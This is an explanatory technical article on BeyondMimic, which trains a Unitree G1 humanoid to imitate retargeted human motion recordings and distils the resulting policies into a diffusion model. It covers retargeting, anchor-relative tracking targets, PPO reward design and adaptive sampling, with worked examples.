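# BeyondMimic: how a humanoid robot learns skills from human motion and combines them for new tasks

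## What BeyondMimic is and the ideas it builds on

BeyondMimic is a method for training a humanoid robot to move like a person by having it imitate recordings of human movement. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley and Stanford University introduced it in August 2025 and demonstrated it on the Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid about as tall as an eight-year-old child. The robot can turn cartwheels, sprint, moonwalk and jump forward with a full turn in the air. It can also follow a joystick, walk to a chosen spot or avoid an obstacle without being trained for those particular tasks.

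*BeyondMimic* (Liao, Truong and colleagues, 2025) has two stages. In the first, called motion tracking, a neural network is trained in a physics simulator until a simulated G1 can follow a given recording from start to finish without falling. The researchers then run the trained network on the real robot. In the second stage, they run the trained networks in simulation, record the results and train a single diffusion model on them, a process called distillation. The diffusion model generates a short stretch of future movement, the robot begins to carry it out, and the model generates again. To set a goal, an engineer writes a cost function, a formula that gives a predicted movement a higher number the further it is from the goal. The gradient of that formula steers the model's output toward movements with lower numbers.

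### The robot

The Chinese company Unitree makes the G1. Unitree's *G1 Brochure* (2025) gives a height of about 130 cm, a weight of about 35 kg, a maximum joint torque of 120 newton-metres and a battery life of about two hours. Weston Robot's technical guide, *G1* (2025), lists 23 joints on the basic model: six in each leg, five in each arm and one at the waist. The research edition, the G1 EDU, can have up to 43, largely because each optional three-fingered hand adds seven. MIT lists a quoted price of $60,000 for the one it bought in 2025.

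Research groups use versions of the G1 with different numbers of joints. *M3imic* (2026), which describes a later whole-body controller, reports a G1 with 29 joints, while *From Generated Human Videos to Physically Plausible Robot Trajectories* (2025) reports one with 23. The August 2025 preprint of BeyondMimic does not give a joint count.

The robot carries a LiDAR, which measures distances with a laser, and a depth camera. RoboStore's *Unitree G1 EDU Ultimate Technical Specifications* also lists an inertial measurement unit, which senses rotation and acceleration, and two encoders on every joint, which measure its angle. BeyondMimic makes little use of the LiDAR and camera. Liao and colleagues used the LiDAR only for movements with a lot of ground contact, such as getting up from the floor. The demonstrations with waypoints and obstacles test movement and not perception because, according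 to the BeyondMimic project page, an external motion-capture system supplied the locations and helped to estimate the robot's state.

Humanoid.Guide's *G1* lists an eight-core processor, with a more powerful Nvidia Jetson Orin module as an option on the research edition. The tracking networks run on the robot's own processor in under a millisecond per step. The August preprint's diffusion model ran on a laptop graphics chip outside the robot and took about 20 milliseconds per step.

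### Basic terms

A policy is the learned function that turns what the robot senses into commands for its joints, many times a second. In BeyondMimic's first stage, the policy's inputs include the current angle and speed of every joint, the velocity of the body, the previous command, and the joint angles and speeds in the recording at that moment. It outputs a position setting for each joint, which the motor control uses to compute a torque. The previous command is the policy's only information about the past.

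Reinforcement learning produces such a policy by trial and error. The policy acts, a formula called the reward scores the outcome, and a training algorithm adjusts the network to make high-scoring actions more likely. In BeyondMimic, the robot earns reward for accurate copying and has to avoid twitching, needless collisions and dangerous joint positions, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *跨校研究推 AI 框架 人形機器人學會高擬真人類動作* (2026).

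The trials take place in a simulator, a program that computes how a body with given masses, joints and motors moves under gravity and contact. An untrained policy falls constantly, which does no damage in simulation but would soon wreck a 35 kg robot. However, no simulator matches reality exactly. Real motors have limits that the simulator may not model, and a real robot must estimate its own position and speed from imperfect sensors. Running a policy on hardware after training it only in simulation is called sim-to-real transfer, and the transfer is zero-shot if no further training follows. Engineers often use domain randomization, varying friction and other physical properties during training so that the policy tolerates errors in the simulation. But Liao and colleagues list excessive randomization among the faults of earlier work, along with jitter and poor motion quality.

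Motion capture records how a person's body moves in three dimensions. Studios traditionally use cameras around a room, but worn sensors also work. In *RoSHI*, Mao, Ng and colleagues (2026) combine nine inertial sensors on the body with camera glasses so that the wearer can record outside a studio. Since people and robots differ in their proportions and joints, engineers must then convert the recording into poses that fit the robot. This step, called retargeting, produces a reference motion. Unitree supplies such motions in an open dataset for its humanoids, including the G1, as reported in Robotics 24/7's *Unitree Robotics teaches humanoids to dance with motion capture data* (2025). For their tracking experiments, Liao and colleagues mainly used Unitree's retargeted version of LAFAN1, a collection of recordings that last several minutes each.

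Diffusion models are best known for generating images. Engineers train one by adding noise to real examples and having a network recover the originals. The trained network can then start from random noise and remove it in steps to produce a new example that resembles the training data. Diffusion models suit movement because there is often more than one good way to continue. For example, a robot can pass a pillar on the left or the right. A network that has learned to give a single average answer may steer the robot straight toward the pillar, whereas a diffusion model can produce either route. In BeyondMimic, the training examples are stretches of robot movement together with the joint commands that caused them.

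### Humanoid imitation before August 2025

Many earlier controllers for legged robots learned without human examples. Engineers wrote a reward for each task and tuned it until the robot walked. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that this can produce robust walking, but every new task required more reward design, and the movement looked unnatural. A Chinese report on the later journal article, 网易's *Science Robotics：机器人会空翻并不稀奇，伯克利、斯坦福团队搞定了“什么时候该空翻* (2026), lists constant stepping, permanently bent knees and heavy impacts as the usual problems with conventional methods.

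In 2018, Xue Bin Peng, Pieter Abbeel, Sergey Levine and Michiel van de Panne published DeepMimic, which trained simulated characters by rewarding them for staying close to a recorded motion. The recording already showed the style, so engineers no longer had to write formulas for what a natural walk or kick looks like. Later animation research extended the idea, and a system called PHC learned a large and varied set of motions in a single policy. But simulated characters have idealized physics, unlimited motor strength and perfect information about their own bodies.

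By mid-2025, efforts to apply the approach to real humanoids had split. Several groups had brought single movements to a high standard. In ASAP, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and NVIDIA had a G1 copy the celebrations of famous athletes. Lindahl (2025), in *New Framework From CMU, NVIDIA Enables Stiff Humanoids To Move With Agility*, describes the best-known celebration, Cristiano Ronaldo's leap with a half turn and outstretched arms. The researchers ran movements on the physical robot, measured where the simulation went wrong, and learned a correction (a "delta action model") that brought the simulator closer to the hardware. Liao and colleagues see a drawback in this method because each motion needed its own correction, which tended to fit only that short clip.

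KungfuBot, known for a side kick, and HuB, known for balancing on one leg, did not use such a correction. Their developers chose the domain randomization by hand instead. Liao and colleagues rate the transfer to hardware as high-quality, but again only for single short motions, and HuB needed separate tuning for each. Tuning each motion separately is workable for a demonstration video, but for a library of hundreds of movements the labour grows with every motion added.

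Other groups trained one policy on many motions. OmniH2O, ExBody and HumanPlus each showed that this could work on a physical robot, though with much lower quality than the animation systems had reached. ExBody's successor, ExBody2, had a G1 waltz with a human partner, as ExplorersWeb reports in *AI Upgrade Allows Robot to Waltz With Human Partner*. Popular Science's headline, *Humanoid robot learns to Waltz with the grace of … a robot*, implied that the dancing lacked grace.

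TWIST, which came later, tracked motions well, but mostly static ones. CLONE and UniTracker focused on gentle walking with responsive arms. GMT managed some dynamic movements but was less accurate in space. It followed the recording's velocity instead of its path through the room, so the robot could drift off that path. Liao and colleagues thought Grandia and colleagues had achieved the best quality, though on a small robot and without dynamic motions.

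These judgments come from competitors, in a survey of related work that offers no measurements. *From Generated Human Videos to Physically Plausible Robot Trajectories*, which appeared in December 2025, provides an independent check on part of the ranking. It tested policies in simulation on human actions taken from AI-generated videos, whereas BeyondMimic was built for studio recordings. Among policies that received privileged information, meaning data available in simulation but not on a real robot, BeyondMimic succeeded on 23.81% of the motions and TWIST on 2.69%. That order agrees with what Liao and colleagues had written about TWIST. GMT reached 4.29% without privileged information, so its figure is not directly comparable. GenMimic, the new method in the same test, succeeded on 86.77%.

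In August 2025, Liao and colleagues thought that no existing system could perform many motions, including highly dynamic ones, with high quality on a real humanoid. They also believed that published research had not shown some of their robot's movements, such as two cartwheels in a row and a 360-degree jump, except possibly on Boston Dynamics' Atlas robot. The August version used the same reward and training settings for every tracking policy, but each policy learned only one recording, which lasted about three minutes and contained many distinct movements. More recent systems such as SONIC and SuperMimic train a single tracking policy on a whole collection of motions.

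A second gap was that a tracker needs a reference for everything it does, so even a flawless one cannot respond to a joystick unless something else supplies the movement. Diffuse-CLoC, a 2025 method whose developers included Huang, Truong and Sreenath of the BeyondMimic team, had already steered simulated characters toward new goals with a diffusion model that generates movements and commands together. BeyondMimic's second stage brings that approach to a physical robot.

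### Three versions of the work

The first preprint is dated 11 August 2025, and two minor resubmissions followed within two days. Its six authors were Qiayuan Liao, Xiaoyu Huang and Koushil Sreenath at Berkeley, and Takara Truong, Guy Tevet and C. Karen Liu at Stanford. Liao, Truong and Huang contributed equally and tossed a coin to decide the order of their names. The three Stanford researchers belong to the university's Movement Lab, which has continued to work with the G1. In *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a G1 tidies a kitchen under the direction of a general-purpose AI model.

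The August version contained the tracking method, with a promise to release its code, and a first diffusion model trained only on walking motions. The developers reported that this model had difficulty switching between distinct skills and often got stuck in the one it was performing.

Liao and colleagues posted a much larger revision on 13 November 2025. Yuman Gao, acknowledged in the August version for helping with the experiments, joined as a seventh author. The diffusion model was now a latent one, meaning that it works with a compressed code learned by a neural network. In the new abstract, the team claims "seamless task switching", which the August model could not do reliably. They also add aerial cartwheels, spin kicks and flip kicks, as well as a new task called motion inpainting, in which the model fills in the movement between a few given poses. Frontier's *BeyondMimic* (2026),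 an index entry that draws on this preprint, also reports a study in which 77 viewers compared the robot's walking and running with its movement under the manufacturer's own controller.

*Science Robotics* published the peer-reviewed article on 26 August 2026. By then, researchers had long used BeyondMimic as a standard of comparison. In November 2026, Frontier reported 295 citations for it.

The number of motion clips differs between versions of the paper, and press reports do not always say which version they follow. The August preprint reports 29 challenging clips from LAFAN1 on the physical robot. Frontier gives 30 clips for the November preprint, out of about 2.5 hours of training motion, and 商傳媒 repeated the figure of 30 in September 2026, after the journal article had come out. For the journal article, 网易 gives the same 2.5 hours but 21 clips, totaling about 15 minutes. Clips vary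 in length, from under six seconds to more than two minutes in the August preprint, so a smaller count does not necessarily mean that the robot did less.

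## Turning recorded human motion into targets for the robot

Before a policy can learn to copy a dance, a recording of the dancer has to be converted into target positions and speeds for the parts of a G1 robot. BeyondMimic uses performances that the game company Ubisoft recorded and Unitree fitted to the robot. Liao and colleagues added the last step, which shifts the targets along with the robot when the robot strays from its path.

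### The recordings

LAFAN1 is named after Ubisoft's research lab, La Forge, which recorded five performers in May 2017. The lab released the data under a noncommercial licence for animation research on filling in the movement between two key poses. Ubisoft La Forge counts 77 sequences with 496,672 frames at 30 frames per second, or about 4.6 hours. Each file name gives a theme, a take and a performer. For example, "dance1_subject2" is the second performer's part in the first take of free dancing. The G1 later performed this whole sequence.

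Liao and colleagues count only 40 references because they used Unitree's version of Ubisoft's dataset. Unitree probably left out motions the robot could not use. Eight of Ubisoft's fifteen themes (walking, dancing, falling and getting up, running, jumping, fighting, sprinting, and a mixture of fighting and sports) contain exactly 40 sequences in total. Most of the remaining sequences involve uneven ground, a gun or people pushing each other.

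The team also added short clips of single movements to compare their robot with earlier ones. Their public software page, HybridRobotics' *BeyondMimic Motion Tracking Code*, lists KungfuBot, ASAP and HuB as the clips' sources.

The later versions of BeyondMimic draw on 2.5 hours of motion. This may be largely the same material as the forty LAFAN1 sequences, which would last about 2.4 hours if they were of average length, but the press accounts do not name the recordings. 网易 reports that the team checked all 2.5 hours in simulation and that some reference motions ran for more than three minutes.

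### Fitting a human movement to the robot

A performer might be half a metre taller than the G1. The simplest way to retarget a movement is to copy the angle of every joint, but the same knee angle on a shorter leg puts the foot in a different place. Araújo, Ze and colleagues (2025) explain in *Retargeting Matters* that the copied movement often leaves the robot floating, sinks its feet into the floor or makes them slide. The joints differ too. A human shoulder turns in any direction, whereas the G1 has three separate hinges there.

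Most methods therefore start with positions. They scale the places of the performer's hands, feet and other key parts to the robot's size, then search for joint angles that put the robot's parts there. This search is called inverse kinematics. In GMR, the method that Araújo and colleagues developed, the scaled target for a body part *b* is

$$p_b^{\text{target}} = \frac{h}{h_{\text{ref}}}\left[s_b\,(p_b - p_{\text{root}}) + s_{\text{root}}\,p_{\text{root}}\right]$$

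Here *p* is a position in the recording, the root is the pelvis, *h* is the performer's height and *h*<sub>ref</sub> is a reference height. Each body part has its own scaling factor *s*, so the arms and legs can shrink by different amounts.

The formula also shows how a foot can slide. Suppose a performer's foot stays planted while the pelvis moves forward by 0.5 m. If the leg is scaled by 0.7 but the pelvis's path by 0.8, the robot's foot slides forward by a tenth of 0.5 m, or 5 cm. Araújo and colleagues found it crucial to scale the pelvis's path by a uniform factor.

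GMR then solves for the joint angles in two passes. The first pass matches the orientation of every key part but the positions of only the hands and feet. The second pass starts from that answer and matches all the positions. This order makes the search less likely to settle on a poor pose. GMR starts each frame from the previous frame's solution, and at the end it shifts the whole recording up or down so that its lowest point touches the floor.

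Scaling positions can still spoil a movement that depends on contact. For example, it may put the robot's hands inside a box that the person was holding. OmniRetarget, which won the best paper award at the robotics conference ICRA in 2026, addresses this with an interaction mesh, a network of links between points on the body and points on nearby objects and the ground. It fits the movement to the robot while changing the spatial relationships between these points as little as possible. In IEEE RAS's *Lujie Yang on Teaching Humanoid Robots by Preserving Interactions*, OmniRetarget's lead author gives the example of climbing, where stable contact matters more than copying the climber's posture exactly. She also acknowledges that OmniRetarget cannot correct a recording that puts a hand on the wrong side of an object.

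Unitree also used an interaction mesh. In its description of the dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing data and AI models, Unitree says it limited the angle and speed of each joint and constrained the hands and feet to stop the feet slipping. But the method does not account for forces or motor strength, and Unitree warns that the robot cannot execute the results perfectly. For example, a jump may look right but require more torque than the motors can produce. The policy then has to learn a movement close to the reference that a real G1 can perform.

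### How retargeting errors affect training

Researchers agree more on the names of the main errors than on how to measure them. For ground penetration, *ReActor* (2026) reports the share of frames in which the robot is more than 1 cm into the floor, while *Human2Humanoid* (2026) reports the average depth of the feet. For sliding, *ReActor* uses the average speed of the feet while they should be on the ground, and *Human2Humanoid* uses the share of frames in which a foot in contact exceeds a speed limit, so the two papers' scores cannot be compared on either error.

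Araújo and colleagues tested how such errors affect BeyondMimic. They took 21 LAFAN1 sequences lasting from about 5 seconds to just over two minutes. They used four versions of each sequence, one each from GMR, the older open-source tools PHC and ProtoMotions, and Unitree. They trained a separate BeyondMimic policy on every version without adjusting the rewards. They then ran each policy 100 times in a second simulator, with irregular timing and errors in the robot's estimate of its own position.

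For 14 of the 21 movements, the choice of retargeting method hardly mattered, and all the policies succeeded more than 98% of the time. Policies for some of the other movements did much worse. PHC had sunk the robot into the floor in two long dances, by 60 cm in one case, and the policies trained on them never finished. In ProtoMotions' version of a stop-and-go run, the legs passed through each other, and the policy finished 26% of the time. GMR introduced sudden jumps in the waist angle in one dance, and the policy trained on it succeeded in 96% of runs in its training simulator but only 51% in the second simulator.

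With Unitree's data, every movement succeeded at least 99% of the time. The robot also copied the motion more closely, with a median position error of 73 mm, compared with 91 mm for GMR and 112 mm for PHC. But the researchers had to choose a suitable starting frame for two of the movements. The policy succeeded in only 47% of runs when it started from the first frame of Unitree's version of a turn, because the robot could not safely get from its standing pose into the recorded one. It always succeeded when it started from frame 49.

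This was a test on one robot, with no crawling or getting up from the floor, and C. Karen Liu is an author of both this paper and BeyondMimic. Still, it means that BeyondMimic's main selling point, that engineers can use the same settings for very different movements, depends on clean references. Unitree has not released its retargeting method, so anyone who wants a movement outside its dataset needs another tool. GMR comes close to Unitree's quality, but *ReActor* found faulty ground contact in the output of both GMR and OmniRetarget. *ReActor* instead retargets inside a physics simulation, which accounts for contact forces from the start.

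### From joint angles to body positions

Unitree's file for the G1 has one row per frame. Each row contains 36 numbers: three for the position of the pelvis, four for its orientation and one for each of the 29 joint angles. At 30 frames per second, a three-minute dance takes up 5,400 rows.

These rows do not directly give the position of a hand, so HybridRobotics' conversion script calculates it. The script starts at the pelvis and works outward through the waist, shoulder, elbow and wrist, applying each joint angle to the robot's known shape. This calculation, called forward kinematics, is the reverse of the search used in retargeting. The script repeats it for every part of the body and stores each part's position, orientation and velocity.

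### Targets that move with the robot

Liao and colleagues conclude that the controller should not track absolute poses, which would mean trying to put each body part exactly where the recording has it. They regard some drift as inevitable, because they push the robot during training and because a real robot never behaves exactly like a simulated one. If the robot slips early in the dance and ends up 0.3 m to the left, every part of its body is then about 0.3 m from its recorded place, however good its posture. The quickest way to reduce that error would be to lunge to the right, which would ruin the dance.

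Instead, they choose an anchor body, usually the pelvis or torso. The anchor's own target stays exactly where the recording has it, so the policy can still learn to return to the path. For every other body part, the software calculates a new target at each step. It takes the horizontal position and heading from the robot's anchor, and the height and tilt from the recording:

$$\hat p_b = p_\Delta + R_\Delta\,(p_{b,m} - p_{a,m}), \qquad \hat R_b = R_\Delta R_{b,m}$$

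The subscript *m* marks a value from the recorded motion, *a* the anchor and *b* another body part. The position *p*<sub>Δ</sub> combines the robot's actual horizontal position with the anchor's recorded height. *R*<sub>Δ</sub> is a rotation about the vertical axis by the difference between the robot's heading and the recorded one. In the August preprint, the calculation is a single product of transforms. As printed, this product also cancels the anchor's recorded rotation, so it is correct only if that rotation is zero, as in the example below. The form used here always matches the preprint's verbal description.

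The targets can follow the robot's heading and horizontal position because a dance on a flat floor works just as well 0.3 m to the left or facing a different wall. They keep the recorded height and tilt because gravity makes those matter. If the targets followed those too, a robot lying on its face could match them all by holding the right pose on the floor.

Suppose that at one moment the recorded pelvis is at the centre of the room, 0.75 m above the floor and facing straight ahead. The left hand is 0.30 m in front of the pelvis, 0.20 m to its left and 0.20 m above it. The robot has drifted 0.30 m to the left and turned 10 degrees to the left. Its pelvis has sagged by 2 cm, but its posture otherwise matches the recording exactly.

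To find the new target, the software turns the hand's offset by 10 degrees. The forward part becomes 0.30 cos 10° − 0.20 sin 10° = 0.26 m, and the leftward part becomes 0.30 sin 10° + 0.20 cos 10° = 0.25 m. The software then adds the robot's drift of 0.30 m to the leftward part, which gives 0.55 m. The height comes from the recording and is 0.75 + 0.20 = 0.95 m.

| Left hand, measured from the centre of the room | Forward (m) | Left (m) | Up (m) |
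|---|---|---|---|
| Where the robot's hand is | 0.26 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Target with the transform | 0.26 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Target without the transform | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.95 |

With the transform, the only error is the 2 cm sag, which the robot should correct. Without the transform, the hand is 35 cm from its target. That target is also 15 cm to the right of the robot's pelvis, so the robot would have to reach across its body with its left hand.

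The velocity targets come straight from the recording, without adjustment for the robot's heading. If the performer walks forward at 1 m/s and the robot has turned 10 degrees to the left, its target is still 1 m/s in the performer's direction, which includes about 0.17 m/s to the robot's right. The velocity targets should therefore help keep the robot moving parallel to the recorded path, but only the anchor's target can bring it back onto that path.

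### Choosing which body parts to track

Each of the robot's 29 joints moves a separate part, and many of these parts are very close together. Each hip and each wrist, for example, has three joints. Liao and colleagues considered tracking every part inefficient and often unnecessary, so they selected a subset. The August preprint does not list which ones.

Tracking everything could also distort the training. The reward depends on the average error across the tracked parts, so three nearly identical parts at one wrist would give that wrist three times the weight. Leaving some parts out loses little, because joints connect them to the tracked parts. For example, if the pelvis, shin and foot are in the right place, the thigh almost has to be as well.

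The robot has to match a position, an orientation, a velocity and a speed of rotation for each selected part. The policy also receives the joint angles in Unitree's file as inputs, but they only indicate which moment of the recording it has reached and are not targets.

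## Training the tracking policies by trial and error in simulation

In HybridRobotics' code, each training run produces one policy from one recording. In each round of training, called an iteration, many copies of the robot attempt parts of the recording, and the program then adjusts the policy's network. A short clip takes one or two thousand iterations, and a three-minute dance takes eight to ten thousand.

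The code makes these adjustments with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. PPO limits how much the policy changes in one iteration to keep a misleading batch of attempts from undoing what the network has already learned.

The copies of the robot run in parallel on a graphics chip. *mjlab* (Zakka, Liao and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer open-source training program that includes BeyondMimic's tracking method and can simulate thousands of robots on a single chip. Its example command, for a simpler walking task, starts 4,096 robots. Each copy moves independently, so one can be practising a landing while another runs up to the jump.

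### One attempt from start to finish

An attempt, or episode, can begin at any point in the recording. The simulator puts the robot in the recorded pose, moving at the recorded speed, so an episode may begin with the robot upside down in the middle of a cartwheel. This lets the policy practise the landing before it has learned the take-off. The simulator also changes the starting pose and speed slightly at random, so the policy must learn to correct errors instead of replaying a fixed series of commands.

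The August preprint does not give the size of these changes or most of the other numerical settings. *モーショントラッキング設定(tracking_env_cfg.py)*, a Japanese guide to Unitree's training code, lists the settings for a G1 tracking task with the same reward structure. Liao and colleagues may have used different values, but Unitree's give an idea of the scale. In Unitree's task, the robot can start up to 5 cm out of place in each horizontal direction, with its tilt off by up to about 6 degrees and its forward or sideways speed off by up to 0.5 m/s.

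The policy receives its inputs and issues a position setting for each joint 50 times a second. After each command, the simulator calculates how the robot moves over the next 20 milliseconds. The program then checks whether the robot has failed, calculates the reward and prepares the next inputs.

Liao and colleagues count an attempt as a failure if the height or tilt of the robot's anchor body differs too much from the recording, or if a hand or foot is much too high or too low. Unitree's task allows height errors of up to 25 cm and tilt errors of up to about 45 degrees. Drifting sideways or turning to face another way does not count as failure.

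The rule about hands and feet keeps a policy from ignoring the movement of a single limb. During a high kick, a performer's torso may stay fairly upright while one foot rises to chest height. A policy that kept both feet on the floor would still match most of the body and receive most of the reward, so it might never learn to kick. With a 25 cm limit, the episode ends once the recorded foot is 25 cm higher than the robot's.

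The rewards for copying are always positive and total up to four points per step, so a robot that falls loses all the points it could have earned afterwards. If most of the rewards were negative, the policy could improve its score by falling early.

### The inputs to the policy and the critic

For a G1 with 29 joints, the inputs that Liao and colleagues describe come to 160 numbers:

| Input | Count | Purpose |
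|---|---|---|
| Joint angles and speeds in the recording | 58 | Identify the current moment of the movement |
| Error in the anchor's position and orientation | 9 | Keep balance and correct drift |
| The robot's own velocity and speed of rotation | 6 | Show how the body is moving |
| The robot's own joint angles and speeds | 58 | Show its current posture |
| Previous command | 29 | Show what the motors are already doing |

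The recorded joint speeds are useful because angles alone can be ambiguous. A leg swinging forward and back, for example, passes through the same pose twice, but in opposite directions.

These inputs cover only the current moment of the recording, so the policy has to learn what comes next, for example that a certain crouch leads to a jump. A network that practises a single recording thousands of times can learn this because the same jump always follows that crouch. It would be harder with a large collection of recordings in which similar crouches led to different movements.

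The policy can infer which way is down from the anchor's orientation error, since it has no direct measurement of this. For example, if the recorded torso is upright and the robot's torso is 10 degrees away from it, the robot is leaning by 10 degrees. The position error similarly shows how far the robot has drifted from the recorded path. When the robot cannot estimate its position reliably, engineers can train a policy without the position error and the linear velocity, which leaves 154 inputs.

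Six of the anchor's nine numbers describe its orientation error. They are two columns of a rotation matrix, and they change smoothly at every orientation. Three angles could describe the same error, but an angle can jump from 359 degrees to 0 when the orientation has barely changed, and neural networks handle such jumps poorly. 网易 reports that the journal version also uses a continuous representation of orientation and gives the policy no history of earlier observations. The team counts both among the choices that together made the transfer to hardware work.

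PPO trains a second network, called the critic, alongside the policy. The critic estimates how much reward the robot will earn from its current situation onward, and PPO compares the reward the robot actually earns with this estimate. If the critic expects 300 more points and the robot earns 340, PPO makes the commands that led to that result more likely. In an easy passage where the critic expected 380 points, PPO would make the commands that earned 340 less likely. Without this comparison, an attempt that began in a hard passage would look worse than one that began in an easy passage, however well the policy had done.

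The critic receives everything the policy receives, plus the position and orientation of every body part relative to the anchor. Liao and colleagues added these so that the critic can evaluate the tracking errors directly in three-dimensional space. The joint angles and the robot's shape already determine these values, so the main benefit of adding them is that the critic does not have to learn the robot's geometry. The physical robot does not need the critic, because only the policy issues commands.

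### The reward

The reward for copying has four parts: one each for the position, orientation, velocity and speed of rotation of the tracked body parts. For each part of the reward, the program squares the error of every body part, takes the average and converts it to a score between 0 and 1:

$$\bar e_\chi = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{b=1}^{n} \lVert e_{\chi,b}\rVert^2, \qquad r_\chi = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\bar e_\chi}{\sigma_\chi^2}\right)$$

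*χ* stands for one of the four quantities, *n* is the number of tracked body parts and *e* is the difference between a body part's target and its actual state. The tolerance *σ* sets how quickly the score falls as the error grows. Liao and colleagues chose the tolerances by experiment. According to the Japanese guide, Unitree's task uses 0.3 m for position, 0.4 radians (23 degrees) for orientation, 1 m/s for velocity and half a turn per second for rotation speed. An error of half the tolerance lowers the score by 22%, and an error equal to the tolerance lowers it by 63%.

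Because of the exponential, some improvements increase the reward much more than others. The table uses the 0.3 m tolerance and assumes every tracked part is the same distance out of place.

| Position error | Score | Gain from reducing the error by 5 cm |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 25 cm | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 60 cm | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 90 cm | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |

When the robot is already within 5 cm of its target, closing the remaining gap barely raises the score, so training does little to encourage abrupt corrections. The score rises most when the robot reduces errors of around 20 cm. At 90 cm the score is practically zero whether the robot improves or not, so the algorithm has almost nothing to learn from. Starting each episode in a recorded pose and ending it after a large error keeps most of the training in the range where improvements change the score noticeably.

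Averaging the errors before taking the exponential also means that one badly placed limb lowers the reward only slightly. Unitree's task tracks 14 body parts. If 13 of them are exactly in place and one hand is half a metre away, the position score is still 0.82. The reward alone therefore gives the policy only a weak incentive to correct a single hand or foot, which is another reason for the separate failure rule.

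The two velocity scores matter most in fast movements. A robot cannot push off again once it has left the ground, so its speed at take-off largely determines the jump. If the policy were scored only on positions, its score would drop only slightly before take-off when the robot was moving too slowly.

Liao and colleagues add the four scores with equal weight and subtract three penalties:

$$r = (r_p + r_R + r_v + r_w) - (c_1 P_1 + c_2 P_2 + c_3 P_3)$$

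The joint-limit penalty, *P*<sub>1</sub>, applies when a joint comes too close to the end of its range. The smoothness penalty, *P*<sub>2</sub>, grows with the change from one command to the next, which discourages jitter. The contact penalty, *P*<sub>3</sub>, counts the body parts, other than the hands and feet, that press against another part of the robot with more than a set force. The weights *c* set how much each penalty matters, and the preprint does not give their values. 商傳媒's account from September 2026 lists the same three things for the robot to avoid, which suggests that the journal version kept these penalties.

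Unitree's task has two more penalties, for joint acceleration and torque, both with very small weights. Liao and colleagues kept the list short because they worried that more penalties would make the robot copy the recording less accurately. A task without a recording needs more penalties. In Zakka and colleagues' walking task, the robot has only a target speed to follow, so the reward also has to discourage foot slip, excessive body rotation and angular momentum.

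An optional reward encourages the robot to keep its anchor on the recorded path. The other targets shift with the robot when it drifts, so they do little to bring it back. Unitree's task includes the optional reward at half weight, and the version by Zakka and colleagues also scores the robot's position in the room.

This training method is broadly similar to DeepMimic's. HybridRobotics describes its reward code as DeepMimic's reward functions with smoothing terms added. Liao and colleagues' contribution lies more in the targets, the short list of penalties and the choice of where each episode starts.

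### Practising the hardest seconds

A three-minute dance may consist mostly of steps and turns that the policy learns quickly, plus a two-second cartwheel. If the program chose starting points evenly, only about 1% of episodes would begin in the cartwheel. Those episodes would also be short, because the robot would soon fall, while episodes in the easy passages could run much longer. As a result, the policy would spend nearly all its practice on moves it could already do.

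Liao and colleagues name ASAP and PHC among the earlier systems that sampled evenly. Their own method, adaptive sampling, starts more episodes where the robot tends to fail. It divides the recording into one-second bins and keeps a failure rate for each. It smooths these rates with an exponential moving average, which combines each new result with the previous average, so a few unlucky falls cannot suddenly change where the robot practises.

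A robot usually falls because of something it did a moment earlier. If it lands badly, for example, the mistake may have been in the take-off. The program therefore gives each bin a share of the failure rates of the bins that follow it:

$$p_s = \frac{\sum_{u=0}^{K-1}\gamma^u\,\bar r_{s+u}}{\sum_{j=1}^{S}\sum_{u=0}^{K-1}\gamma^u\,\bar r_{j+u}}$$

In this formula, *r̄*<sub>s</sub> is the smoothed failure rate of bin *s*, and *S* is the number of bins. The kernel length *K* is the number of bins the program takes into account, including the bin itself. The decay rate *γ* is less than 1, so a failure counts for less the later it comes. (The decay rate appears as *γ* in the preprint's text but as *α* in the formula.) The denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

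Finally, the program mixes in some even sampling:

$$p'_s = \frac{\lambda}{S} + (1-\lambda)\,p_s$$

The uniform share *λ* guarantees that every bin gets some practice. Without it, the program might no longer start episodes in passages with no recent failures. Training changes the whole network, so practice on a cartwheel can make the policy worse at an ordinary step it had already mastered, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

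Take a recording of four seconds in which the robot takes off in the second second and often falls in the third. The failure rates are 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.2. With a decay rate of 0.8, a kernel length of 2 and a uniform share of 0.1, the calculation is:

| Second | Failure rate | Weight including the next second | Probability before mixing | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 + 0.8 × 0 = 0 | 0 | 0.025 |
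| 2 | 0 | 0 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | 0.333 | 0.325 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.76 | 0.528 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 + 0 = 0.20 | 0.139 | 0.150 |

Almost a third of the episodes now start between the one- and two-second marks, even though the robot never falls there. Without the kernel, only 2.5% would start there, and the robot would have far fewer chances to improve its take-off.

This example assigns each failure to the second in which the robot falls. The preprint's wording could also mean the second in which the episode started, but its reason for using the kernel fits the first reading better.

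An untrained policy fails everywhere, so the probabilities start out nearly equal. They shift toward the harder passages as the policy masters the easier ones. In the three-minute dance, if the robot eventually failed only during the two-second cartwheel, the same settings would put about 90% of the starts in those two seconds and the second before them.

The probabilities depend only on the relative sizes of the failure rates, so they would stay the same if all four rates in the example fell to a tenth of their values. This keeps practice focused on the passages that are still hardest, but it could also waste effort on a faulty recording. If one passage placed the robot so far below the floor that no policy could follow it, the program would keep assigning most episodes to that passage.

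The general idea predates BeyondMimic. In 2023, *Learning a Single Policy for Diverse Behaviors on a Quadrupedal Robot* used adaptive sampling to concentrate on a four-legged robot's hardest skills without losing the others. *GMT* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2025) balances easy and difficult motions while training a single humanoid policy. BeyondMimic applies the idea within one long recording, second by second.

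To measure the effect of adaptive sampling, BeyondMimic trained policies for five recordings with and without it. It counted the training iterations until the policy could complete the whole movement in a second simulator, MuJoCo.

| Recording | Iterations without adaptive sampling | Iterations with it |
|---|---|---|
| Cristiano Ronaldo celebration (short) | 3,000 | 1,500 |
| Swallow balance (short) | 2,800 | 1,800 |
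| dance1_subject1 | Failed at a cartwheel | 8,000 |
| dance2_subject1 | Failed at a spinning jump | 9,000 |
| fightAndSports1_subject1 | Failed at a balance | 10,000 |

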